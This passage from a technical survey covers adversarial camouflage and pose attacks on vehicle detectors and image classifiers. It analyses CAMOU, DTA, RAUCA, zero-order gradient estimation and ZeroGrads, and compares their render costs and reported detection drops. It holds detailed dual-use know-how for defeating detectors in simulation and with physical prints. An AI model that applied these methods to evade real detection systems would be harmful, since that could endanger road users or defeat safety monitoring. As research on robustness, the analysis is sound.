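Another way to get a gradient is to train a neural network to imitate the realistic renderer, since a network is always differentiable. Zhang, Foroosh and colleagues (2019), in *CAMOU*, went further and trained one network to imitate both the simulator and the detector. The network takes a camouflage pattern and predicts how well the detector will find the painted vehicle. The method alternates between two tasks:

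1. Train the network on the detector's results for camouflaged vehicles in the simulator.
2. Search for the camouflage with the lowest predicted detection score.

The attacker doesn't need the detector's weights, because the network replaces both factors of the chain rule. But training only matches the predicted scores to the real ones, while the attack depends on the slopes of the predicted scores. If the prediction differs from the true score by $0.01\sin(200x)$, it is never wrong by more than 0.01, but its slope can be wrong by 2. The search also favours patterns whose scores the network underestimates. Alternating between training and the search helps with this, because training can then correct the network's errors near the current pattern.

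Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *DTA*, rebuilt CAMOU for a Toyota Camry in CARLA and compared it with their own method and with a genetic algorithm, which improves patterns by trial and selection without a gradient. The table gives average precision against two detectors from 2020:

| Camouflage | EfficientDet-D0 | YOLOv4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Random pattern | 0.62 | 0.89 |
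| CAMOU | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Genetic algorithm | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| DTA | 0.34 | 0.76 |

CAMOU did only slightly better than a random pattern, and worse than the search that used no gradient. The comparison covers whole methods, so it doesn't show how much of CAMOU's weakness came from the imitation network. It also comes from the developers of a competing method.

### DTA: learning how paint changes the image

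DTA imitates only the renderer and uses the real detector's gradient for the rest. Its network receives a CARLA image of the car in a fixed reference colour, with the background removed. From this it computes four colour maps, which it combines with the new paint by subtraction, addition and multiplication. At each pixel, the result amounts to

$$I = m\,\eta + b$$

where $\eta$ is the paint colour at that pixel, $m$ describes how strongly the lighting and material scale it, and $b$ adds whatever does not depend on the paint, such as a highlight or a tyre. The derivative with respect to the paint is simply $m$. Because $m$ and $b$ do not change with the paint, images in different colours determine the slope as well as the value, which avoids CAMOU's main weakness.

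Suryanto and colleagues trained and validated the network on about 30,000 CARLA images, covering 75 locations, eight camera directions and 50 flat colours. They compared three network designs at three depths. The best had a mean squared error of 0.00068 on new locations and colours, or a typical error of about 7 on the 0-to-255 scale. If that average includes the blank background, the error on the car itself is larger. This ablation measured only image accuracy, so it does not show whether a better imitation produces a stronger attack.

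Flat training colours hide two kinds of error. The first involves bounced light. The earlier formula for a door lit partly by the road, $\rho\,(1 + 0.2\,w)$, also fits a boot lid of reflectance $\rho$ below a spoiler of reflectance $w$. In training, the lid and spoiler always have the same colour $c$, so the lid's brightness is $c + 0.2c^2$. At $c = 0.5$, the slope of this brightness with respect to $c$ is 1.2. The network attributes all of it to the lid's paint, although 0.1 comes from the spoiler's.

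The second error is in the position of the pattern. DTA covers the car with a repeated pattern of 16 by 16 colours. During optimization, it shifts, scales and rotates a flat sheet of this pattern to match the camera, but in the final test Unreal Engine applies the pattern to the car's surface. Training uses single flat colours, which look the same wherever the pattern falls, so it cannot reveal or correct the mismatch. On a curved panel, the gradient may therefore reach the wrong colours. Suryanto and colleagues acknowledge that the projection can be inaccurate on complex shapes, and they add random shifts and rotations to make the pattern robust to this error. *ACTIVE* (Suryanto, 2023) later adopted triplanar mapping, which projects the pattern from three perpendicular directions.

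DTA also worked outside the simulator, where its camouflage reduced EfficientDet-D0's average precision from 0.94 to 0.34 and YOLOv4's from 0.96 to 0.61 on a 3D-printed 1:10 Tesla Model 3 photographed at ten places. The test used only one camouflaged model and none with a random pattern, though a random pattern had accounted for much of the effect in CARLA.

### RAUCA: separating the pattern from the weather

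*RAUCA* (Zhou, Lyu et al., 2024) solves the position problem by using Neural Mesh Renderer to place the texture and a network, the environment feature extractor, to add the light and weather. The network takes a CARLA image of a white car from the same viewpoint and produces two maps. The method multiplies Neural Mesh Renderer's image by the first map and adds the second. In fog, for example, the first map can reduce the paint's contrast and the second can add the grey of the fog.

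The training set contained 69,120 CARLA images of an Audi E-Tron in several preset colours, under 16 combinations of sun height and fog density. The training loss gave more weight to images in which the car was small, which reduced the rendering error at 20 metres from 6.76 to 5.23.

Zhou and colleagues then optimized textures with and without the extractor, using images from either a single kind of weather or all 16. The table gives YOLOv3's average precision in CARLA:

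| Weather during optimization | Neural Mesh Renderer alone | With the extractor |
|---|---|---|
| One kind | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 16 kinds | 0.64 | 0.30 |

For comparison, YOLOv3 scored 0.70 on the unaltered car and 0.62 on a random texture. Without the extractor, varied weather did not help, and the optimized texture was about as effective as a random one. Zhou and colleagues suggest that varied weather made the images less realistic by placing a clearly lit car against a dark or foggy background.

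This is a more direct test of realistic rendering than PAV-Camou's, because the extractor changes the appearance of the adversarial paint itself. In the earlier notation for lighting, it approximates the comparison between $S_{\text{full}\to\text{full}}$ and $S_{\text{simple}\to\text{full}}$, with CARLA as the full model. However, the extractor adds sunlight, shadows and fog together, so the gain cannot be attributed to any one of them. The training images and the test also both came from CARLA, which favours a network that has learned CARLA's look.

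RAUCA's results were less favourable in real fog. Zhou and colleagues photographed printed camouflages on 1:12 model cars at different times of day and in fog from a smoke machine. Across all conditions, RAUCA lowered YOLOv3's average precision to 0.195, and ACTIVE, the next best, lowered it to 0.231. In fog, RAUCA lowered it only to 0.200, compared with 0.158 for DTA and 0.163 for ACTIVE, although neither had used varied weather during optimization. Zhou and colleagues note that they could not keep the fog density constant. The extractor may also have learned features of CARLA's fog that real fog lacks.

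Later camouflage methods kept the extractor's basic design. *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (2024), which extends RAUCA, optimizes the flat texture map directly instead of separate colours for each triangle. *CNCA* (2024) combines a similar network with PyTorch3D.

DTA and RAUCA use their networks in the forward pass as well, so the detector receives an imitation of the CARLA image. An attacker could instead render the painted car in CARLA at every step and use the network only for the derivative, as in BPDA. Errors in the imitated image would then not affect the detector's response, but errors in $m$ would still affect the gradient. Each step would also take as long as a CARLA render.

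## When can zero-order estimates replace analytic gradients?

An attacker can estimate gradients without the renderer's derivatives by rendering the scene with slightly different parameters, running the attacked model on each image and comparing the losses. Because this zero-order estimate needs only loss values, it works with a closed program such as a game engine, and it includes every lighting effect the program draws. The method requires extra renders, and the number depends mainly on how many scene parameters the attacker wants to change.

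### From loss values to a gradient

Central differences nudge one parameter at a time. A Taylor expansion gives the loss on either side of the current setting:

$$L(p \pm \delta) = L(p) \pm \delta L'(p) + \tfrac{\delta^2}{2} L''(p) \pm \tfrac{\delta^3}{6} L'''(p) + \dots$$

Subtracting one side from the other cancels the even terms, so

$$\frac{L(p+\delta) - L(p-\delta)}{2\delta} = L'(p) + \tfrac{\delta^2}{6} L'''(p) + \dots$$

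Halving $\delta$ cuts the error of a central difference on a smooth loss to about a quarter. But if each loss value carries independent random noise with standard deviation $\tau$, halving $\delta$ also doubles the noise in the estimate, which has standard deviation $\tau/(\sqrt{2}\,\delta)$. With $d$ parameters, a full gradient takes $2d$ renders. One-sided differences take only $d+1$, because they all use the same unperturbed render, but their error on a smooth loss shrinks only in proportion to $\delta$.

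Gaussian smoothing nudges all the parameters at once. Let $u$ be a list of $d$ independent standard normal numbers and $s$ the size of the nudge. The average loss around $p$ is

$$L_s(p) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(p + su)\big] = \int L(q)\,\varphi_s(q-p)\,dq$$

where $\varphi_s$ is a bell curve of width $s$. In the integral, $p$ appears only in the bell curve, which has a simple derivative: $\nabla_p\,\varphi_s(q-p) = \frac{q-p}{s^2}\,\varphi_s(q-p)$. Substituting $q = p + su$ gives

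$$\nabla L_s(p) = \frac{1}{s}\,\mathbb{E}\big[u\,L(p+su)\big]$$

This formula is correct on average but noisy. If the loss is about 2 everywhere nearby and $s = 0.1$, each sample is about $20u$, whatever the slope. The antithetic form uses the fact that $u$ and $-u$ are equally likely:

$$\nabla L_s(p) = \frac{1}{2s}\,\mathbb{E}\big[u\,\big(L(p+su) - L(p-su)\big)\big]$$

The constant 2 now cancels. If the two losses differ by 0.01, the sample is $0.05u$.

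Both renders in a pair should use the same viewpoint, lighting and background. If the loss varies between random viewpoints with a standard deviation of 0.3, and $s = 0.01$, using a different viewpoint for each render would add noise of about $0.3\sqrt{2}/0.02 = 21$ to the estimated slope. Different pairs can use different viewpoints, so an EOT step over eight viewpoints needs 16 renders with one random pair per viewpoint, while central differences on nine pose numbers would need 144.

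### Why smoothing includes a moving edge

The derivation never differentiates $L$, so the loss can jump. Take the earlier row of pixels, with a foreground of 0.85, a background of 0.2 and an edge at position $p$. An ordinary rasterizer gives a pixel centred at $c$ the foreground colour as soon as the edge passes $c$, so its derivative is zero before and after. Averaged over random shifts of the edge, the pixel's colour is $0.2 + 0.65\,\Phi((p-c)/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, and its derivative is no longer zero:

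| Distance from the edge to the pixel's centre | Derivative, $s$ = 1 pixel | Derivative, $s$ = 5 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 pixels | 0.259 | 0.052 |
| 1 pixel | 0.157 | 0.051 |
| 5 pixels | 0.000001 | 0.031 |
| 10 pixels | 0 | 0.007 |
| Sum over the whole row | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The sum is correct for both widths, but a wider nudge spreads it over more pixels, so the attacker gets a direction even when the edge is far from the pixels that matter. Shadow edges and reflected outlines need no special treatment, because each render redraws them.

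However, the attacker minimizes the blurred loss $L_s$, whose minimum can be at a different pose from that of the original loss. Suppose that one wrong pose lowers the loss by 1, but only within about 1 degree, while another lowers it by 0.5 over about 10 degrees. If both dips are shaped like bell curves, smoothing with $s$ = 5 degrees reduces the first to a depth of 0.20 and the second to 0.45, so the second becomes the deeper one. Smoothing also flattens dips more with each extra parameter. A dip as wide as $s$ in every direction keeps 71% of its depth with one parameter but only 13% with six.

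This preference may help in a physical attack. The blurred loss is the EOT objective for an attacker who expects random errors in $p$, for example because someone will place the object by hand. An attacker who needs one exact digital image can start with a large $s$ and reduce it.

### How noise grows with the number of parameters

Suppose the loss is nearly linear over the distance $s$, with gradient $g$. The average of $N$ antithetic pairs then has the correct mean and a total variance of

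$$\frac{d+1}{N}\,\|g\|^2$$

When $N$ is much smaller than $d$, most of the estimate is noise perpendicular to the gradient. If the loss curves equally in all directions and the attacker chooses the best step size, the expected progress is $N/(N+d+1)$ times what the exact gradient would give.

| What the attacker changes | Parameters | Renders for central differences | Progress from one random pair |
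|---|---|---|---|
| Position and rotation | 6 | 12 | 12.5% |
| The nine-number pose search | 9 | 18 | 9% |
| Repeated tile of 8 by 8 RGB colours | 192 | 384 | 0.5% |
| 1,024 by 1,024 RGB texture | 3,145,728 | 6,291,456 | 0.00003% |

Under these assumptions, random pairs need about $2(N+d+1)$ renders to match the progress of one exact gradient step, slightly more than the $2d$ that central differences need. Random directions therefore spread the renders over many small steps without reducing their total number. They need fewer renders when the loss curves strongly in only a few directions.

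The noise also depends on the nudge size $s$. With the one-sided formula, variance grows as $1/s^2$ as $s$ shrinks. Pairing removes this growth on a smooth loss, but the variance still grows roughly as $1/s$ when edges cross random sample points. Independent noise in the two renders brings back the $1/s^2$ growth, so a path tracer should use the same random seed for both.

### The break-even point

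Let $K$ be the cost of one analytic gradient, measured in loss evaluations (one render plus one forward pass through the model). Let $q$ be the share of the exact gradient's progress that the analytic gradient achieves. This is the squared cosine of the angle between the two, provided the angle is below 90 degrees. Central differences make more progress for the same cost if

$$2d < \frac{K}{q}$$

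If backpropagation through a simple renderer and the model takes twice as long as the forward pass, $K$ is 3. Central differences are then faster than a correct gradient ($q = 1$) only when there is a single parameter. Redner's edge sampling takes 10 to 20 times as long as rendering, which raises the limit to 5 to 10 parameters if the model's running time is negligible.

A wrong gradient raises the limit much further. In the earlier two-vertex example, where the renderer omitted a boundary term of 0.65 and kept an interior term of −0.05, $q$ was 0.006. At that angle and $K = 3$, central differences would be worthwhile for up to about 250 parameters. If the analytic step raises the loss, its speed is no advantage.

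In *Plateau-reduced Differentiable Path Tracing*, Fischer and Ritschel (2022) found that one gradient step in Mitsuba 3 took as long as about 16 plain renders on a task that moved an object seen only by its shadow. By that measure, central differences are faster than the analytic gradient for a six-number pose, which takes 12 renders, and slightly slower for a nine-number pose, which takes 18. The timing predates the faster differentiable integrators of Mitsuba 3.7.0, so the break-even point may now be lower.

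Attackers can make texture affordable by using a small basis, for example

$$T = T_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} z_j B_j$$

where $T_0$ is the original texture, the $B_j$ are fixed patterns and the attacker optimizes only the $k$ weights $z_j$. The repeated 8 by 8 tile is such a basis, with $k = 192$. At 0.02 seconds per render, one gradient takes about 8 seconds, compared with 35 hours for the full texture.

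The basis helps only if it contains patterns that affect the model. Let $\rho$ be the share of the full gradient's squared length that lies within the basis, whose patterns are orthogonal and equally long. The condition becomes $2k/\rho < K/q$. For random patterns, $\rho$ is about $k/d$, so the left side is again about $2d$ and the attacker gains nothing. If the tile captured half of the squared gradient, the left side would be 768, still far above what backpropagation requires. A small basis therefore makes a texture attack feasible in a closed renderer, but an accurate texture gradient is still preferable where one is available.

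### What Zeng and colleagues' two experiments compare

Zeng and colleagues used both analytic gradients and zero-order estimates. They obtained the success rates given earlier, including 88.41% on ResNet-34 by changing surface normals, with their differentiable renderer. They also used zero-order optimization to attack scenes in Blender, both for object classification and for visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about a picture of simple shapes. As a baseline, they attacked the pixels of the same images directly.

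| Task and attacked model | Step limit | Pixel attacks that succeeded | Scene attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, AlexNet (2012) | 500 | 99 of 102 | 14 of 102 |
| Classification, ResNet-34 (2015) | 200 | 102 of 102 | 6 of 102 |
| Question answering, IEP (2017) | 500 | 66 of 100 | 22 of 100 |

The gap between the Blender attack's 6 of 102 for ResNet-34 and the surface-normal attack's 88.41% can't be attributed to the zero-order gradient alone, because the two attacks changed different things. The surface normals formed an image with two angles per pixel, or 401,408 numbers for a 448 by 448 render, and each number affected only a small part of the picture. The Blender classification attack had 14 numbers for light, colour, position and rotation, most of which changed many pixels together. The illumination result is a closer comparison, at 14.16% against Blender's 5.9%,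 although the differentiable renderer's light map could also vary in far more ways than Blender's five lighting numbers.

The two attacks also used different constraints and optimizers. The differentiable attack capped each pixel's change and took up to 120 steps using only the gradient's sign. The Blender attack penalized the total image change and used Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter. Zeng and colleagues also chose different test images for each setting and fine-tuned the classifiers separately. ResNet-34 reached 79.35% accuracy in the differentiable setting and 68.88% in the Blender setting.

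With a higher step limit, more than 22 of the 100 Blender scene attacks would probably have succeeded. For question answering, raising the limit from 500 to 1,200 steps increased the number of successful pixel attacks from 66 to 93. Zeng and colleagues kept the limit at 500 to reduce computation.

The perturbation $\delta$ may also have been too small. It was 0.0001 for classification. If Blender output ordinary 8-bit images, changing a colour by $\delta$ in each direction would alter a pixel by at most 0.0002 before rounding, about a twentieth of one brightness level. After rounding, roughly 19 pixels in 20 would not change, and the rest would change by a whole level.

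### Smoothing a path tracer

Zero-order estimates can sometimes beat an analytic gradient that accounts for edges, as Fischer and Ritschel showed in 2022. In one of their tasks, the optimizer had to turn a mug so that its handle appeared on the right. Once the handle disappeared behind the mug, a tiny rotation no longer changed the image in a useful way, so the correct gradient was close to zero. Such a flat region of the loss is called a plateau. Mitsuba's optimization got stuck there, while random nudges large enough to bring the handle back into view led to the right rotation.

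Their method smooths the image rather than the loss. It renders the scene at pairs of perturbed settings to estimate $dI/dp$, then multiplies the result by $dL/dI$. It needs few renders:

- **The mug's rotation:** one parameter, 2 renders per step and 400 steps, or 800 renders in all.
- **The hidden object's position:** 2 renders per step and 400 steps.
- **Sorting 75 coloured shapes:** 150 coordinates, 16 renders per step and 4,000 steps, or 64,000 renders. Central differences would have needed 300 renders per step.

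After the same number of steps, the mean squared error in the hidden object's position was 0.0018 with smoothing and 5.06 with Mitsuba's gradient, which moved the object so far away that its shadow left the picture. A pose attack needs a limit on movement to prevent a similar failure, since an optimizer can always make a detector miss an object by moving it out of view.

On the shadow task, with positions scaled to run from 0 to 1, the optimizer got stuck when the initial smoothing width $s$ was below 0.2, much as it had with Mitsuba's gradient. With $s$ near 1, many samples fell outside the camera's view and the optimization diverged. Fischer and Ritschel fixed this by widening the field of view from 40 to 60 degrees.

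They also averaged Mitsuba's analytic gradients over the same kind of random nudges. This usually beat the unsmoothed gradient but did worse than the zero-order estimate. They explain that many samples lay close to the current setting, where the gradient held little information, and that they could not direct samples to better places without knowing the gradient in advance.

*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) examines the same trade-off in physics simulators used to train controllers, such as those for robots. Collisions in these simulators resemble edges in rendering. Differentiating the simulator can give a biased gradient, while a zero-order estimate includes the jump at a collision but has high variance. According to *Backpropagating Through Simulation* (2026), Suh and colleagues identified two main factors that determine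 which gradient works better, the smoothness of the reward and the size of the simulator's derivatives. This supports using zero-order estimates where edges dominate, but only by analogy, since the study did not test renderers or attacks.

### Adding noise inside a rasterizer

Attackers who can modify the renderer can avoid re-rendering the whole scene for each perturbation. *Differentiable Rendering with Perturbed Optimizers* (Le Lidec, Laptev and colleagues, 2021) adds random noise only to the rasterizer's two discrete choices: whether a triangle covers a pixel, and which triangle is nearest. It estimates the derivatives of those choices from random samples and differentiates the remaining steps as usual. Each choice involves only the triangles at one pixel, so the estimates for a large mesh are less noisy than they would be if the attacker perturbed every vertex and measured only the final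 loss.

This approach also explains some of the mesh rasterizers described earlier. If the noise in a coverage test follows a logistic distribution, the test's average result is exactly a sigmoid, the curve Soft Rasterizer uses. Gumbel noise gives Soft Rasterizer's rule for blending depths. Soft Rasterizer can therefore compute these averages with formulas, while other noise distributions require sampling.

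The variance of the estimate is roughly proportional to $1/(M\varepsilon^2)$, where $M$ is the number of samples and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the noise. Le Lidec and colleagues reduce it by subtracting the result without noise from every sample. This doesn't change the average, since the noise is symmetric. When they tried to recover a cube's rotation from a starting error of 20 degrees, about 80% of runs with two samples got to within 5 degrees. Without the subtraction, fewer than half got that close. Eight samples were enough for stable results.

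They also compared Gaussian noise with Soft Rasterizer, counting a run as solved if its final error was below 10 degrees:

| Starting error | Soft Rasterizer | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 20 degrees | 84% | 93% |
| 50 degrees | 75% | 84% |
| 80 degrees | 55% | 67% |

Because the samples run in parallel, increasing their number from eight to 64 hardly changed the time per step, but memory use rose from 218 to 440 megabytes. The attacked model runs only once per step, but the attacker needs the model's weights to compute $dL/dI$ by ordinary backpropagation.

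### Millions of parameters in an ordinary rasterizer

In *Transforming a Non-Differentiable Rasterizer into a Differentiable One with Stochastic Gradient Estimation*, Deliot, Heitz and Belcour avoid the growth of noise. They nudge every parameter up or down at random and render the scene, then reverse all the nudges and render it again. Normally, the change in the total loss would contribute to every parameter's gradient estimate, so a texture element on the bonnet would receive noise from pixels that show the wheels.

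The loss is a sum of squared errors at individual pixels, and the renderer records which triangle and texture element each pixel shows. The method can therefore use the change in a pixel's error to estimate gradients for only that triangle and texture element. Each pixel has 12 relevant parameters, however large the scene is, because the triangle has nine corner coordinates and the texture element has three RGB values.

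In one test, they optimized 3,150,972 parameters using 16 images per step. Each step took 21 milliseconds on an Nvidia RTX 4090, compared with 33 milliseconds for nvdiffrast using 8 images, and the two methods produced results of similar visual quality when given equal optimization time. Central differences would have needed 6.3 million renders per step. They also perturbed the parameters more than Zeng and colleagues did, moving vertices by 1 to 2 pixels and changing texture colours by one level of the texture's file format.

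The method does not transfer directly to attacks, because a classifier's loss is not a sum of separate pixel errors. An attacker with the model's weights can get round this by treating the sensitivities $u_i = dL/dI_i$ as constants for one step and using

$$L \approx \text{constant} + \sum_i u_i \cdot I_i(p)$$

Each pixel then has its own term again, though only for small changes in the image. An attacker without the weights has only the total loss, so the noise again grows with all 3 million parameters. Deliot and colleagues also limit the method to direct visibility. If a car's shadow darkens a patch of road, the car's parameters are not on that patch's list of relevant parameters, so their gradient estimate omits the shadow's effect.

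### Reusing earlier renders

All the estimates so far discard their samples after each step. Fischer and Ritschel (2024), in *ZeroGrads*, use a small neural network to carry information forward. Each step works as follows:

1. Choose a few random settings near the current scene parameters and compute the loss for each.
2. Train the network a little further so that it predicts those losses.
3. Differentiate the network with respect to the scene parameters and move them along its gradient.

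CAMOU also trained a network to imitate a detector's response. ZeroGrads needs no training data in advance, and its network only has to be accurate near the current setting. Because this network changes slowly, it averages out some of the noise from step to step.

ZeroGrads used 2 samples per step for problems with 3 to 24 parameters, and 20 for problems with 1,024 to 196,608. The largest was a 256 by 256 RGB texture, the earlier example that needs 393,216 renders per step with central differences. With the same number of renders, a genetic algorithm and simulated annealing, another gradient-free search method, did not converge. But a step based on 20 renders is not as good as one based on 393,216. The texture task was also fairly easy, as Fischer and Ritschel acknowledge, because the loss was smooth and each texture element had its own independent target colour. A classifier's loss, by contrast,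 depends on combinations of colours across the image.

ZeroGrads reports that its gradients still have higher variance than analytic ones and usually perform worse where a specialized method exists. It is more useful for problems without one. It recovered how strongly a material bends light, a parameter that the version of Mitsuba it used could not differentiate, and it handled whole-number settings such as the number of strands in a woven surface.

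| Method | Example problem | Cost per step | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau-reduced path tracing | 150 coordinates | 16 renders | Any renderer, plus the model's weights |
| Perturbed optimizers | Rotation of a cube | 1 render with 2 to 8 noise samples inside it | The rasterizer's code and the model's weights |
| Stochastic rasterizer gradients | 3,150,972 mesh and texture values | 16 images | A record of what each pixel shows, plus the model's weights |
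| ZeroGrads | 196,608 texture values | 20 renders | Loss values only |

The example problems show how few renders a step can take, but they all involve matching a target image, so they don't show how many steps an attack would need.

### Genetic texture search

*CNCA* explains that early attacks on vehicle detectors used black-box search because the attacks' renderers were not differentiable. A genetic algorithm, for example, keeps a set of candidate patterns, renders each one, and changes or combines the best to make new candidates.

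*Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator* (2020) describes a search of this kind. The search applies each pattern to the car, renders the car from several camera positions, and averages the detector's scores. It uses random local mutations to find a promising direction, then makes larger updates in that direction. The car's texture measures 2,048 by 2,048 pixels, so central differences on every colour value would take about 25 million renders for one viewpoint.

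According to *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors*, the genetic approach instead searched for one pattern and repeated it over the whole vehicle. The repeated pattern is another low-dimensional basis, which may explain why genetic search did better than CAMOU in the earlier comparison even though it failed on the full texture in the ZeroGrads test. However, with a repeated pattern, the attacker cannot paint the roof and the door differently to suit their different light.

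### Estimating some parameters and differentiating others

Zero-order estimates are most attractive for pose. A rigid object has six degrees of freedom, the gradient depends heavily on moving edges, and 12 renders per viewpoint are practical if each takes a fraction of a second. Consistent with this, Alcorn and colleagues reached the target pose more often with finite differences than with the gradient of Neural Mesh Renderer. A full texture has millions of parameters and no moving edges, so an attacker with access to a differentiable renderer should normally use its gradient. If the renderer is closed, the attacker needs a small basis or a method such as ZeroGrads.

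An attack that changes both texture and pose can compute the two gradients differently in the same step. It backpropagates to the texture with a renderer that ignores moving edges, such as Mitsuba's `prb`, and estimates the pose gradient by central differences of the loss. If the texture gradient takes as long as 3 loss evaluations and the pose gradient takes 12, a step takes 15, about the same as the 16 renders measured for one analytic gradient in Mitsuba. Updating the pose only every tenth step lowers the average to 4.2 evaluations per step. Texture and pose should have separate step sizes, because the pose estimate is likely to be noisier.

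If the attacked model is much slower than the renderer, the attacker can take finite differences of the rendered images instead of the loss. Suppose a render takes 0.02 seconds, a forward pass through the model 0.2 and a backward pass 0.4. For nine pose parameters, differencing the loss runs the model 18 times and takes about 4 seconds. Differencing the images and multiplying the results by $dL/dI$, which is computed once, takes about 1 second. Differencing the images requires access to the model's weights, and the pose changes must be small because $dL/dI$ describes the loss's response only near the current image.

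Shape attacks can be split by scale. Fine bumps involve thousands of vertices but affect the image mostly through shading, which an ordinary analytic gradient covers. The effect of stretching, bending or widening the whole object depends on its outline, but perhaps ten numbers can describe these changes. Central differences on those ten numbers take 20 renders and capture the effect of edge motion, which a shading-only gradient omits.
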